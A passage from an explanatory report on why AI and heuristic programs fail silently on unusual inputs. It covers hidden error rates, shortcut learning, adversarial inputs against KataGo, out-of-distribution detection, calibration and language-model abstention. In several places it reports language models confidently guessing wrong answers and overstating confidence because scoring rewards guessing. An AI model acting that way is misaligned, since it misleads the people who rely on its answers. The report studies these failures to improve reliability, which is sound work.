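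The programs almost never gave warnings, and most repairs worked better on the examples that had prompted them than on the wider problem. Both results make sense for programs that choose by comparing scores. Such a program scores bad choices the same way as good ones, and it usually doesn't calculate how well past cases support the score.

The failures needed different repairs. MYCIN could not represent a patient's death, so adjusting its existing rules would not have produced good advice on cholera. Waymo's software recognised the school buses and the floodwater but responded wrongly, so its priorities needed to change. Faster computers largely solved Berliner's problem in chess but helped much less with the rings in Go.

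The dangerous inputs were also unusual in different ways. A ring almost never occurs in normal play, whereas a pneumonia patient with asthma looks just like many patients in the training records, and only the treatment would have been new. All six cases are failures that someone noticed, so we can't infer from them how many gaps remain undiscovered or how many programs have none that matter.

### How much an average can hide

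Suppose that a program's overall error rate is e, and that one situation makes up a fraction p of its inputs. If the error rate is r in that situation and q in all the others, then

e = p × r + (1 − p) × q

The last term can't be negative, so p × r can't be more than e. The error rate in the situation, r, can therefore be as high as e/p, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows this limit for a program that is 99.9 per cent accurate (e = 0.001).

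| How often the situation arises | e/p | Highest possible error rate in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 100% |

This program makes 1,000 errors in a million inputs. A situation that arises once in 2,000 inputs would come up 500 times, so even if the program failed every time, those failures would be only half of its errors. Fixing them all would raise its accuracy only from 99.9 to 99.95 per cent. Fog was this rare in the earlier aircraft example, appearing in 50 of 100,000 images.

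The same 1,000 errors could instead come from 100 situations that each arise once in 100,000 inputs. Overall accuracy alone can rule out complete failure in any one of these situations only if it is above 99.999 per cent.

The formula gives the worst case, and most programs will do better. If the errors fell evenly, the program would fail on 0.1 per cent of inputs in every situation. But the average is the same either way, so a developer can't tell from it which program they have. They would have to measure the situation separately, which they can do only if they have thought of it. Waymo's record per mile likewise doesn't show whether its cars' failures are concentrated around stopped school buses.

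Average accuracy puts no limit on how often a program fails on unfamiliar inputs. If the training distribution contains no snow, a test drawn from it won't either, so the program could fail on every snowy runway and still score 100 per cent.

### Why heuristics work, and where they stop

The arithmetic shows how a serious failure can go unnoticed, but not why programs fail in some situations and succeed in others. Lenat (1981), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, offered an explanation based on why rules of thumb work. He imagined a function, Appropriateness(action, situation), that measures how well an action suits a situation. His central assumption was that this function is continuous and does not change over time. If so, an action that suits one situation will also suit most very similar situations, and a rule that would have helped in the past will probably help again.

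On this account, a heuristic fails where the continuity breaks. "If an object is falling, catch it" is a good rule for most objects, but Lenat noted that people burn themselves every year by catching clothes irons and soldering irons. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true, but it is often misleading in real analysis. Any function a person draws will probably be smooth everywhere, even if the conjecture also covers functions that are not. The conjecture will then look true because the drawn function is smooth, which the conjecture does not assume.

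Lenat sketched graphs of a heuristic's usefulness across a range of tasks. Usefulness is typically positive over some range, negative just outside it, and zero further away, where the rule no longer applies and so does no harm. MYCIN fits this pattern well. When a doctor entered the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program rejected the name. Cholera was close enough to the cases it was built for that its rules still applied, and the program gave dangerous advice. A heuristic program is therefore most likely to fail silently just beyond its proper range, where inputs still look acceptable.

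The best evidence in Lenat's paper comes from AM, his program for discovering mathematical concepts. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. Of the first 200 concepts it defined, 125 were acceptable, meaning that they were well known to mathematicians and led to interesting conjectures. Only 29 of the next 300 were acceptable. By then AM was working in number theory but still relied on heuristics for sets, and it was defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

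When Lenat added one general heuristic suited to the new subject, AM's success rate rose from about 10 per cent (29 acceptable concepts among 300) to 11 per cent (27 among 247). The missing heuristics therefore explain the decline only if AM needed many more of them, as Lenat believed. The rate may also have declined because well-known concepts become scarcer as a program moves beyond the elementary ones.

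Lenat called his assumption a useful fiction and pointed out that nobody had agreed on how to arrange situations along an axis. He also thought that usefulness often drops suddenly instead of declining smoothly. Chess fortresses are an example. White may win if Black's defences have one way in, but the game is a draw if Black closes it, even though the two positions look almost the same.

Some failures don't fit Lenat's account so easily. Decoding a message with a shift of 12 takes the same procedure as decoding one with a shift of 13, yet GPT-4 could do only the second with any success. KataGo's evaluation changed sharply when researchers broke a ring without affecting who was winning. In both cases, what was right in one situation was still right in the other, but the program treated them differently. The account needs a second condition, that the program measure similarity by the features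 that matter.

### Shortcuts

A program can learn to judge by the wrong features if they predict the right answers in its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by their position instead of their appearance.

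At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures. A program could tell the moons from the stars by their shape, their location or their number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

| Rule | Ordinary test | Test with random locations | Test with random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the shape | Works | Works | Works |
| Use the location | Works | Fails | Works |
| Count the white pixels | Works | Works | Fails |

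The ordinary test can't distinguish between these rules, however many pictures it contains. A test with random locations would expose one shortcut and miss the other. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, the type KataGo uses, could not have learned the location rule because of how it processes images. A designer can therefore sometimes exclude a shortcut in advance, but only after recognising it.

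The shortcuts that programs learn from real data are often reasonable guesses. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can recognise cows by the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Another network, different from the program that predicted deaths from pneumonia, learned to detect pneumonia from the X-rays of several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

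Suppose, for example, that two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 300 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A program that recognises only the hospital gives every patient a risk of 30 per cent at the first and 1 per cent at the second. There are 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The program ranks 297,000 of these pairs correctly and gives equal scores in another 219,900, which count as half. Its AUC is therefore 0.78, although it uses no information about the lungs. At a third hospital it would give everyone the same score, and its AUC would be 0.5.

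### Equally accurate programs can fail differently

Two programs trained in the same way may learn different shortcuts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many programs that do equally well on held-out data. Such a procedure returns one of these programs more or less arbitrarily, even if they behave differently on other inputs.

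To test for this, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate the initial weights and other random choices. They then tested all 50 on the standard images, distorted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The last column gives the standard deviation, a measure of how much the copies' results varied.

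| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The copies scored almost the same on the standard images, but their scores varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's standard score was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted images, so a developer who chose the copy with the highest standard score would not reliably get the most robust one.

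The differences between copies are still much smaller than the accuracy they all lost. An unlucky seed might lower accuracy on pixelated images by a few points, while pixelation lowered it by 56. Underspecification therefore explains why similar programs fail differently, but most of the loss in this experiment came from a weakness they shared.

Even small differences between copies of a program could matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The copies' results varied more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. The new-camera test had only 287 images, so the exact size of the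 difference is uncertain.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the test and the program's purpose. The asthma case was such a conflict, because the network had to learn the misleading pattern to score well. When a procedure is underspecified, there may be a better program that is no less accurate on average, but the developer needs some other test to find it.

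### When someone chooses the inputs

All these averages depend on how often each situation arises, and an adversary can change that. Suppose that a program is 99.9 per cent accurate in ordinary use but always fails in a situation that arises once in 2,000 inputs. Someone who can create that situation at will can make the program fail every time. If such people supply just 1 per cent of its inputs, the overall error rate becomes

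0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011

That is 11 times the rate in ordinary use. The program has not changed, and the original measurement was correct for the inputs it covered. KataGo's adversary did this in Go by setting up a ring in practically every game.

Unusual inputs can also become more common without an adversary. During a power cut in San Francisco, many Waymo cars met dark traffic lights at once, though such lights are normally rare. In the study of taxi routes, forced detours made one model reach positions where it tended to lose track of its location much more often. An adversary is usually worse because they can look for new weaknesses after a repair, but in either case the old average accuracy no longer applies.

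### The simplex method, which fails by being slow

Computer scientists often use worst-case analysis, which treats a method's inputs as if an adversary chose them. This can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a good method look useless. The standard example is the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947 for linear programming. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity, such as a factory's profit, within a set of limits, such as the available labour and materials. All the relationships must be linear, meaning that each quantity is multiplied only by a fixed number.

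The limits enclose a many-sided region. The simplex method starts at one corner and moves along the edges to better corners until it can't improve any further. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems that can make this take extremely long. With two variables, one of their problems is to make x₂ as large as possible when

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and ¼x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − ¼x₁

The region has four corners, at (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1), and the last is the best. The method could go there directly from (0, 0), but it could also visit all four in order, since x₂ rises at every step, from 0 to ¼, ¾ and 1. Each additional variable doubles the number of corners. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and a computer visiting a million a second would need about 36 years to visit them all.

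In practice, the method is fast, and the number of steps usually grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, offered an explanation that combines the worst case with an average. If T(x) is the running time on input x, they define three measures:

- worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x
- average case: the mean of T(x) over random inputs x
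- smoothed: the maximum, over all inputs x, of the mean of T(x + a small random change)

Suppose that, of 1,000 neighbouring inputs, 999 take 10 steps and one takes 10,000. The worst case is 10,000 steps, but if a small random change to any of these inputs is equally likely to produce each of the 1,000, the mean after the change is about 20. An isolated bad input therefore has little effect on the smoothed measure. A large cluster of bad inputs would still have a large effect, because a small change to one of them would usually produce another. If the cluster was rare enough, though, it could have almost no effect on an ordinary average.

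Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time that grows only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the problem's size. They concluded that someone would have to be unlucky to hit an input on which such a method performs badly.

This explanation is incomplete. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that over 99.9 per cent of the numbers in most real linear programs are zero, whereas the random changes in Spielman and Teng's proof make every number non-zero. If the changes leave the zeros alone, the method can still take exponentially long on Klee and Minty's problems. The theory also gives better guarantees when the data contain more random error, whereas software makers recommend entering data as precisely as possible. Bach and colleagues analyse the method with features of real software, such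 as small tolerances for violating the limits, and prove that with these features it is fast under certain assumptions about the scale of the inputs.

A bad input for the simplex method is much less dangerous than one for the programs in the table of cases. The method stops only when it has found the best answer or established that no answer satisfies the constraints or that the quantity can grow without limit. Rounding can cause small errors, but usually the trouble is that the method takes too long, which a user can notice and respond to by trying another method. A chess program stops on time whether or not its move is sound. Its designers made it fast by replacing a proof with an estimate, so the user doesn't get the warning that a long wait would have given.

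### When a simple rule beats a complex model

Heuristics can fail beyond the cases they summarise, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued against replacing them with models that use as much information as possible. He thinks a simple rule can predict better than a complex model in an uncertain and changing world, because it does not depend on details of the past that may not recur.

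*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compares a very simple rule with Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers had chosen 45 variables from 50 million search queries. The paper reports that the model failed to predict the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and that a larger version with about 160 variables then overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks. At one point in early 2013, Google Flu Trends predicted more than double the official share, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). Google shut it down in 2015.

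The simple rule predicted that this week's share would equal last week's. The researchers compared the two, and a regression that adjusts last week's figure using two numbers re-estimated every week, from March 2007 to August 2015. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points. For scale, Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* puts the average share of flu visits at 1.8 per cent.

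| Method | Using final official figures | Using the figures first published |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's share | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's share | about 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The simple rule had about half the error of Google's model on the final figures. The second column is a fairer test of the rule, because forecasters would not have had the corrected figures at the time. That column leaves out some weeks, mostly in summer, for which the first figures were unavailable. The rule still did much better than Google's model, though the regression had a slightly smaller average error.

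These results are a good reason to test a complex model against a simple rule before trusting it. They are weaker evidence that the rule did better because it was simple. The rule used the previous week's official figure, while Google's model used searches, so the two differed in information as well as design. A model that combined searches with the official figures might have beaten both.

The average error can also hide the simple rule's failures. If the share of visits for flu rose from 2 to 4 per cent in a week, the rule would be 2 percentage points too low, or ten times its average error, when hospitals most needed a warning. But anyone who reads the rule can see that it will be late whenever the share changes quickly. Nobody outside Google could have predicted from the published information where its model would fail, because the company kept the search terms secret. For this report,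 that difference is the strongest part of Gigerenzer's case, because users are less likely to be caught out by a failure they can predict.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that complex models do well in stable settings and give chess and Go as examples. KataGo shows that stable rules are not enough to make a program reliable, because its opponents can choose positions unlike those it learned from.

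### Does more data close the gap?

Many developers hope that a large enough set of examples will eventually cover the unusual cases. Geirhos and colleagues doubted this in 2020, writing that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by a few orders of magnitude, because even very large datasets contain systematic biases. Evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) explains mathematically why collecting more of the same data is an inefficient way to cover rare cases. Suppose a task consists of many patterns, the k-th most common of which has a frequency proportional to 1/kᵅ, and a program learns each pattern after seeing enough examples of it. With D examples, the program will have learned roughly the first D^(1/α) patterns. The total frequency of the rest, which determines its remaining error, shrinks in proportion to D^(−(α−1)/α). When α is close to 1, rare patterns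 make up a large share of the total, and extra data helps very little.

| α | Exponent (α − 1)/α | Data needed to halve the remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times as much |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2,048 times as much |

The calculation assumes that examples arrive at random and that learning one pattern does not help with another. These assumptions may make the problem look harder than it is, because a developer can deliberately collect rare examples, and a program that learns a general method can apply it to patterns it has never seen.

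Some evidence suggests that rare examples do help in this wider way. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) studied language models trained on worked solutions to problems. Most solution methods appeared only occasionally, and larger training sets included more of them. Models trained on the larger sets used these rare methods more often and solved more new problems with them. The larger sets also contained more ordinary solutions, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rare ones. But it is evidence against the general claim that more data only reinforces what a model already does.

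In driving, the kind of data seems to matter more than the amount. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a system that turns ordinary single-camera videos into the multi-camera recordings that a driving program learns from. In simulation, the additional recordings made driving programs more robust to rare events, but the benefit of video from other sources depended on how closely it matched those events. If the same is true on real roads, more footage of open freeways would do little to help a car handle closed lanes.

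The most direct test varied the amount of data and kept everything else about each task the same. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) assembled eight prediction tasks from records such as bank transactions and weather measurements. They trained programs on between 10,000 and about ten million examples, then tested them on data that differed from the training data in natural ways, usually because it came from a later period. To predict flight delays, for example, the programs learned from flights in 2016 to 2022 and were tested on flights in 2024.

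More training data improved the results on most of the tasks, even though conditions had changed. But the benefit depended on the validation data, which developers set aside to choose a program's settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation data came from the same period as the training data, extra examples could make a program better on familiar data and worse on the later data. This happened on several tasks, starting at around a million examples, and it affected neural networks more than programs built from decision trees. When the validation data resembled the conditions of use, the neural networks generally held steady or improved as the training set grew.

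A developer who looked only at the familiar data would have seen steady progress while some of these programs got worse at their intended job. The researchers could avoid this because they had records from the later period for validation, but no such records exist for conditions that have not yet occurred.

More data would not have helped with asthma. Ten million more records of patients who had received intensive care would only have given a more precise estimate of how well such patients do.

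## Whether a program can tell that an input is beyond its competence

If developers can't collect examples of every situation, it would help for a program to give a warning when it can't handle an input. Most classifiers produce a confidence score between 0 and 100 per cent, but this is not a reliable warning because the score can be very high on an input unlike anything in the training data.

### How confidence grows far from the data

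A neural network that sorts inputs into classes gives each class a score, f. The softmax formula then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in class k = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … )

Suppose a program tells two species of fish apart by length alone, and its training examples were 20 to 40 cm long. Its score for the longer species, B, is (length − 30)/10, and its score for species A is the negative of that.

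| Length | Score for A | Score for B | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 35 cm | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 40 cm | −1 | 1 | 88% |
| 80 cm | −5 | 5 | 99.995% |

The last row might be a young shark. The program was trained on no examples of that length, yet its confidence is higher than for any fish in its training data. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and the probabilities it gives A and B always add up to 100 per cent, so "neither" gets no probability.

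Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit outputs zero if its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. A network of these units divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear formula, like the ones for the fish.

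The proof takes almost any input x and multiplies it by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one and stay there. There, the score of class k is α × sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ and aₖ are fixed. As α grows, the gap between the score of the class with the largest sₖ and the other scores grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100 per cent. The argument fails only if classes tie for the largest sₖ, which the researchers thought hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

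They also tried this on images of random noise. For a network trained on handwritten digits, multiplying the pixel values by about 1.5 was typically enough to produce 99.9 per cent confidence. For one trained on house numbers, it took a factor of about 28. Many of the resulting pixel values were too large for a real image, but after the researchers cut them back to the permitted range, the networks' confidence still exceeded 95 per cent on at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

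The theorem covers inputs that can be arbitrarily far from the training examples, but pixel values have limits, so it doesn't prove that a network will be confident about a photograph of an unknown animal. The result also depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues showed that an older type of network, whose scores shrink with distance from the training examples, gives every class nearly the same confidence when an input is far from all of those examples.

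### Calibration

A program is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when its confidence is 80 per cent. A common way to calibrate a program is temperature scaling. The developer divides all the scores by a number T before applying softmax, and chooses T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples.

With T = 2, confidence for the 40 cm fish falls from 88 to 73 per cent, but confidence for the shark is still 99.3 per cent, higher than for any fish in the training range. The held-out fish were of ordinary length, so the developer had no reason to choose a T that would correct the confidence for sharks.

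Calibration is also an average, so a calibrated program can still get every picture of snow wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an extreme example. A program whose confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

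In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple detector that has since served as the standard baseline. It flags an input as unfamiliar if the network's highest softmax confidence is below a threshold. This works better than the shark example suggests, because networks are usually somewhat less confident about unfamiliar photographs. One of Hein and colleagues' networks, trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles, averaged 95 per cent confidence on new pictures of those classes and 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers. But the two ranges overlapped so much that a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar pictures also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

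Many later detectors use the network's internal features instead of its final scores. Some measure how far an input lies from the average of each class, relative to how much that class normally varies. If fish of species B average 35 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the shark is 15 standard deviations away, so the detector flags it. Others measure the distance to the nearest training examples or combine several signals. For models that match pictures with text, a detector can add a list of names outside the known classes and flag any picture that fits those names too well.

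In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. They also built a new test from mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures with 1,000 classes. They found 655 pictures that belonged to none of the classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The table gives results for the most accurate classifier, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures.

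| Unfamiliar pictures | Wrongly accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked for pictures of known classes | 16.9% |
| Places | 25.3% |
| The 655 mislabelled pictures | 65.0% |

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because each row uses whichever of the 21 did best on that set. But human labellers had already got the mislabelled pictures wrong, so those pictures are harder than most inputs a classifier would receive.

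The best result on the 655 pictures, about 51 per cent, came from a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers had given it a list, written by a language model, of close relatives of each known class. When they gave it the correct names of the things in the pictures instead, it wrongly accepted only 6 per cent. The model could distinguish most of these pictures from the known classes, but only when given the right names in advance, which a developer can't supply for something nobody has thought of.

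Progress has been slow on some pairs of image sets. Hein and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.72 for using softmax confidence to detect unfamiliar CIFAR-10 pictures in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Four newer methods listed in *AOE* (2026) score between 0.75 and 0.78. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough.

### What familiar examples can't teach

A detector usually has to learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a 2022 paper by Zhen Fang and colleagues, proves that in some settings no method can do this reliably, however many examples it gets, particularly when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

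The fish example shows why. Suppose that in one sea the only unknown animals are sharks over 60 cm long, and in another the only unknown animals are a third species about 35 cm long, the same length as B. The training data from the two seas are identical. A detector that accepts 35 cm fish does well in the first sea but misses the third species in the second. A detector that rejects them does badly in both, because it rejects members of B.

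A program may be unable to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs even when they never overlap with familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, in one such setting, detection is learnable only if the method can choose from practically every possible rule, and methods normally have far less choice.

These results concern guarantees that hold across a range of possible conditions, so they don't imply that detectors are useless. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and note that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case, rather than having a single limit. Developers still have to make some assumption about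 what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, and they can't use the training data to check whether it is true.

### Inputs that look ordinary

A program can fail on inputs that resemble its training data, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many failures. A 35 cm plastic bottle is exactly as long as the average fish of species B. The fish program measures only length, so a detector that uses the program's features would not flag the bottle. Similarly, if a network recognises cows by the grass behind them, a detector that uses the network's features may not flag a dog in a field.

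In other cases, such as the pneumonia patients with asthma and the school buses that Waymo's cars drove past, the input is familiar but the program handles it wrongly. A detector compares the input with past inputs, so it does not check for this kind of error.

An adversary can also make a strange input look ordinary. Hein and colleagues slightly altered their noise images to raise the confidence of the network trained on animals and vehicles. Its average confidence on the altered noise reached 100 per cent, higher than on real photographs. They then trained the network to have low confidence on such noise, and the average fell to 11 per cent. But on photographs from the related CIFAR-100 collection, the average stayed at 76 per cent. As with KataGo's rings, training on one kind of example did little for another kind.

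### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of inputs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent. When only one is wrong, their answers will usually differ, and a person can look at the input.

Models trained on the same data seldom make independent errors, though. If a developer trained ten versions of the fish program, their formulas would differ slightly, but all ten would confidently put the shark in species B. Even the two types of Go network misjudged rings. Disagreement between models can reveal errors that depend on chance differences in training, but not errors that every model shares.

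### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, the program returns a set of labels instead of one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right label at least as often as the developer has specified, for example 80 per cent of the time, even if the confidence scores are poor.

The developer sets aside some labelled examples that the program hasn't trained on. For each one, the developer calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the program's confidence in the right label. Suppose nine examples give these scores, in order:

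0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90

For an 80 per cent guarantee, the developer takes the score in position 8, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.60. The program then includes every label with an error score of 0.60 or less, which means a confidence of at least 40 per cent.

| Confidence in salmon | Confidence in trout | Confidence in perch | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|
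| 95% | 3% | 2% | Salmon |
| 52% | 43% | 5% | Salmon, trout |
| 36% | 33% | 31% | Empty |

A set with two labels, or none, is a reason to ask a person. The set is guaranteed at least an 8 in 10 chance of including the right label if the new example comes from the same source as the other nine. The new example's error score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, and the set includes the right label whenever that score is among the lowest eight.

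This reasoning assumes exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the ten examples are equally likely. The assumption fails when conditions change. If the nine pictures show dry runways and the new one shows snow, the new picture's error score may well be higher than all the others. The set doesn't necessarily grow when this happens. A program that is 99.995 per cent confident about a shark returns a set with one label, as it does for the easiest fish.

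Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all inputs. A program could meet an 80 per cent target and still leave out the right label for every picture of fog.

### Stated confidence in language models

A user can also ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded the probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower scores are better. An answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Picking at random from four options and stating 25 per cent every time scores 0.1875 on average.

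Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, so their answers were less informative than random guesses labeled as guesses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. The comparison with people is weak because one author wrote all the questions and only one person took the test, but the differences between the models are large.

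Some models contain better information about their own errors than their outputs show. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The method improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that a problem was unsolvable even when the model answered it.

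Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested abstention directly by giving 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises or missing information. Training a model to reason at length made it worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that this benchmark sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A problem that has an answer the model can't find therefore counts as answerable, although this is the case that matters most for a program working beyond its competence.

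### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers reward models for guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper worked this way.

They propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is t/(1 − t), guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The table shows the expected score for a guess; "I don't know" always scores 0.

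| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Their paper also explains why models make such errors, particularly about rare facts. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

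*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in Nature, tested a simple remedy. Each of four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so the remedy would have lowered their results under ordinary scoring.

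The argument about scoring convincingly explains why an uncertain model would guess, but new scoring rules can't by themselves make a model uncertain when it should be. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 95 per cent will answer under every rule in the table, including when it is wrong.

Models have become much better at abstaining on at least one test that deducts points for errors. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced its 6,000 factual questions, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, and the lowest rate then was 28 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test. In October 2026 the company reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from which it had removed questions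 that had become too easy.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. If it answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines the other 576, its rate is 24 out of the 600 it didn't answer correctly, or 4 per cent. Other models got the three highest net scores, which also give credit for right answers. The questions are about facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model that applies a faulty method to an unusual problem.

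### What abstention costs

A confidence score prevents errors only if something acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. Acting on the score means sending some inputs to a person or a fallback system, including many that the program would have handled correctly.

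*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) measured this trade-off in a small language model, Qwen3-8B, trained with a reward that scored an admission of uncertainty as highly as a right answer. On one set of factual questions, the trained model declined 55 per cent. Its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22 to 40 per cent, though most of its answers were still wrong. The number of right answers fell by less than 15 per cent, so the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that developers can adjust the trade-off directly by changing the reward for "I don't know".

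The right balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a program receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and fails on every unfamiliar input that its detector doesn't flag. Each false alarm takes 1 unit of a person's time. The middle row uses roughly the rates from the NINCO test, and the other two rows are invented.

| Detector's threshold | False alarms | Missed failures | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | If it costs 20 | If it costs 200 |
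|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags little | 99 | 50 | **349** | 1,099 | 10,099 |
| Middle | 495 | 17 | 580 | **835** | 3,895 |
| Flags a lot | 1,980 | 5 | 2,005 | 2,080 | **2,980** |

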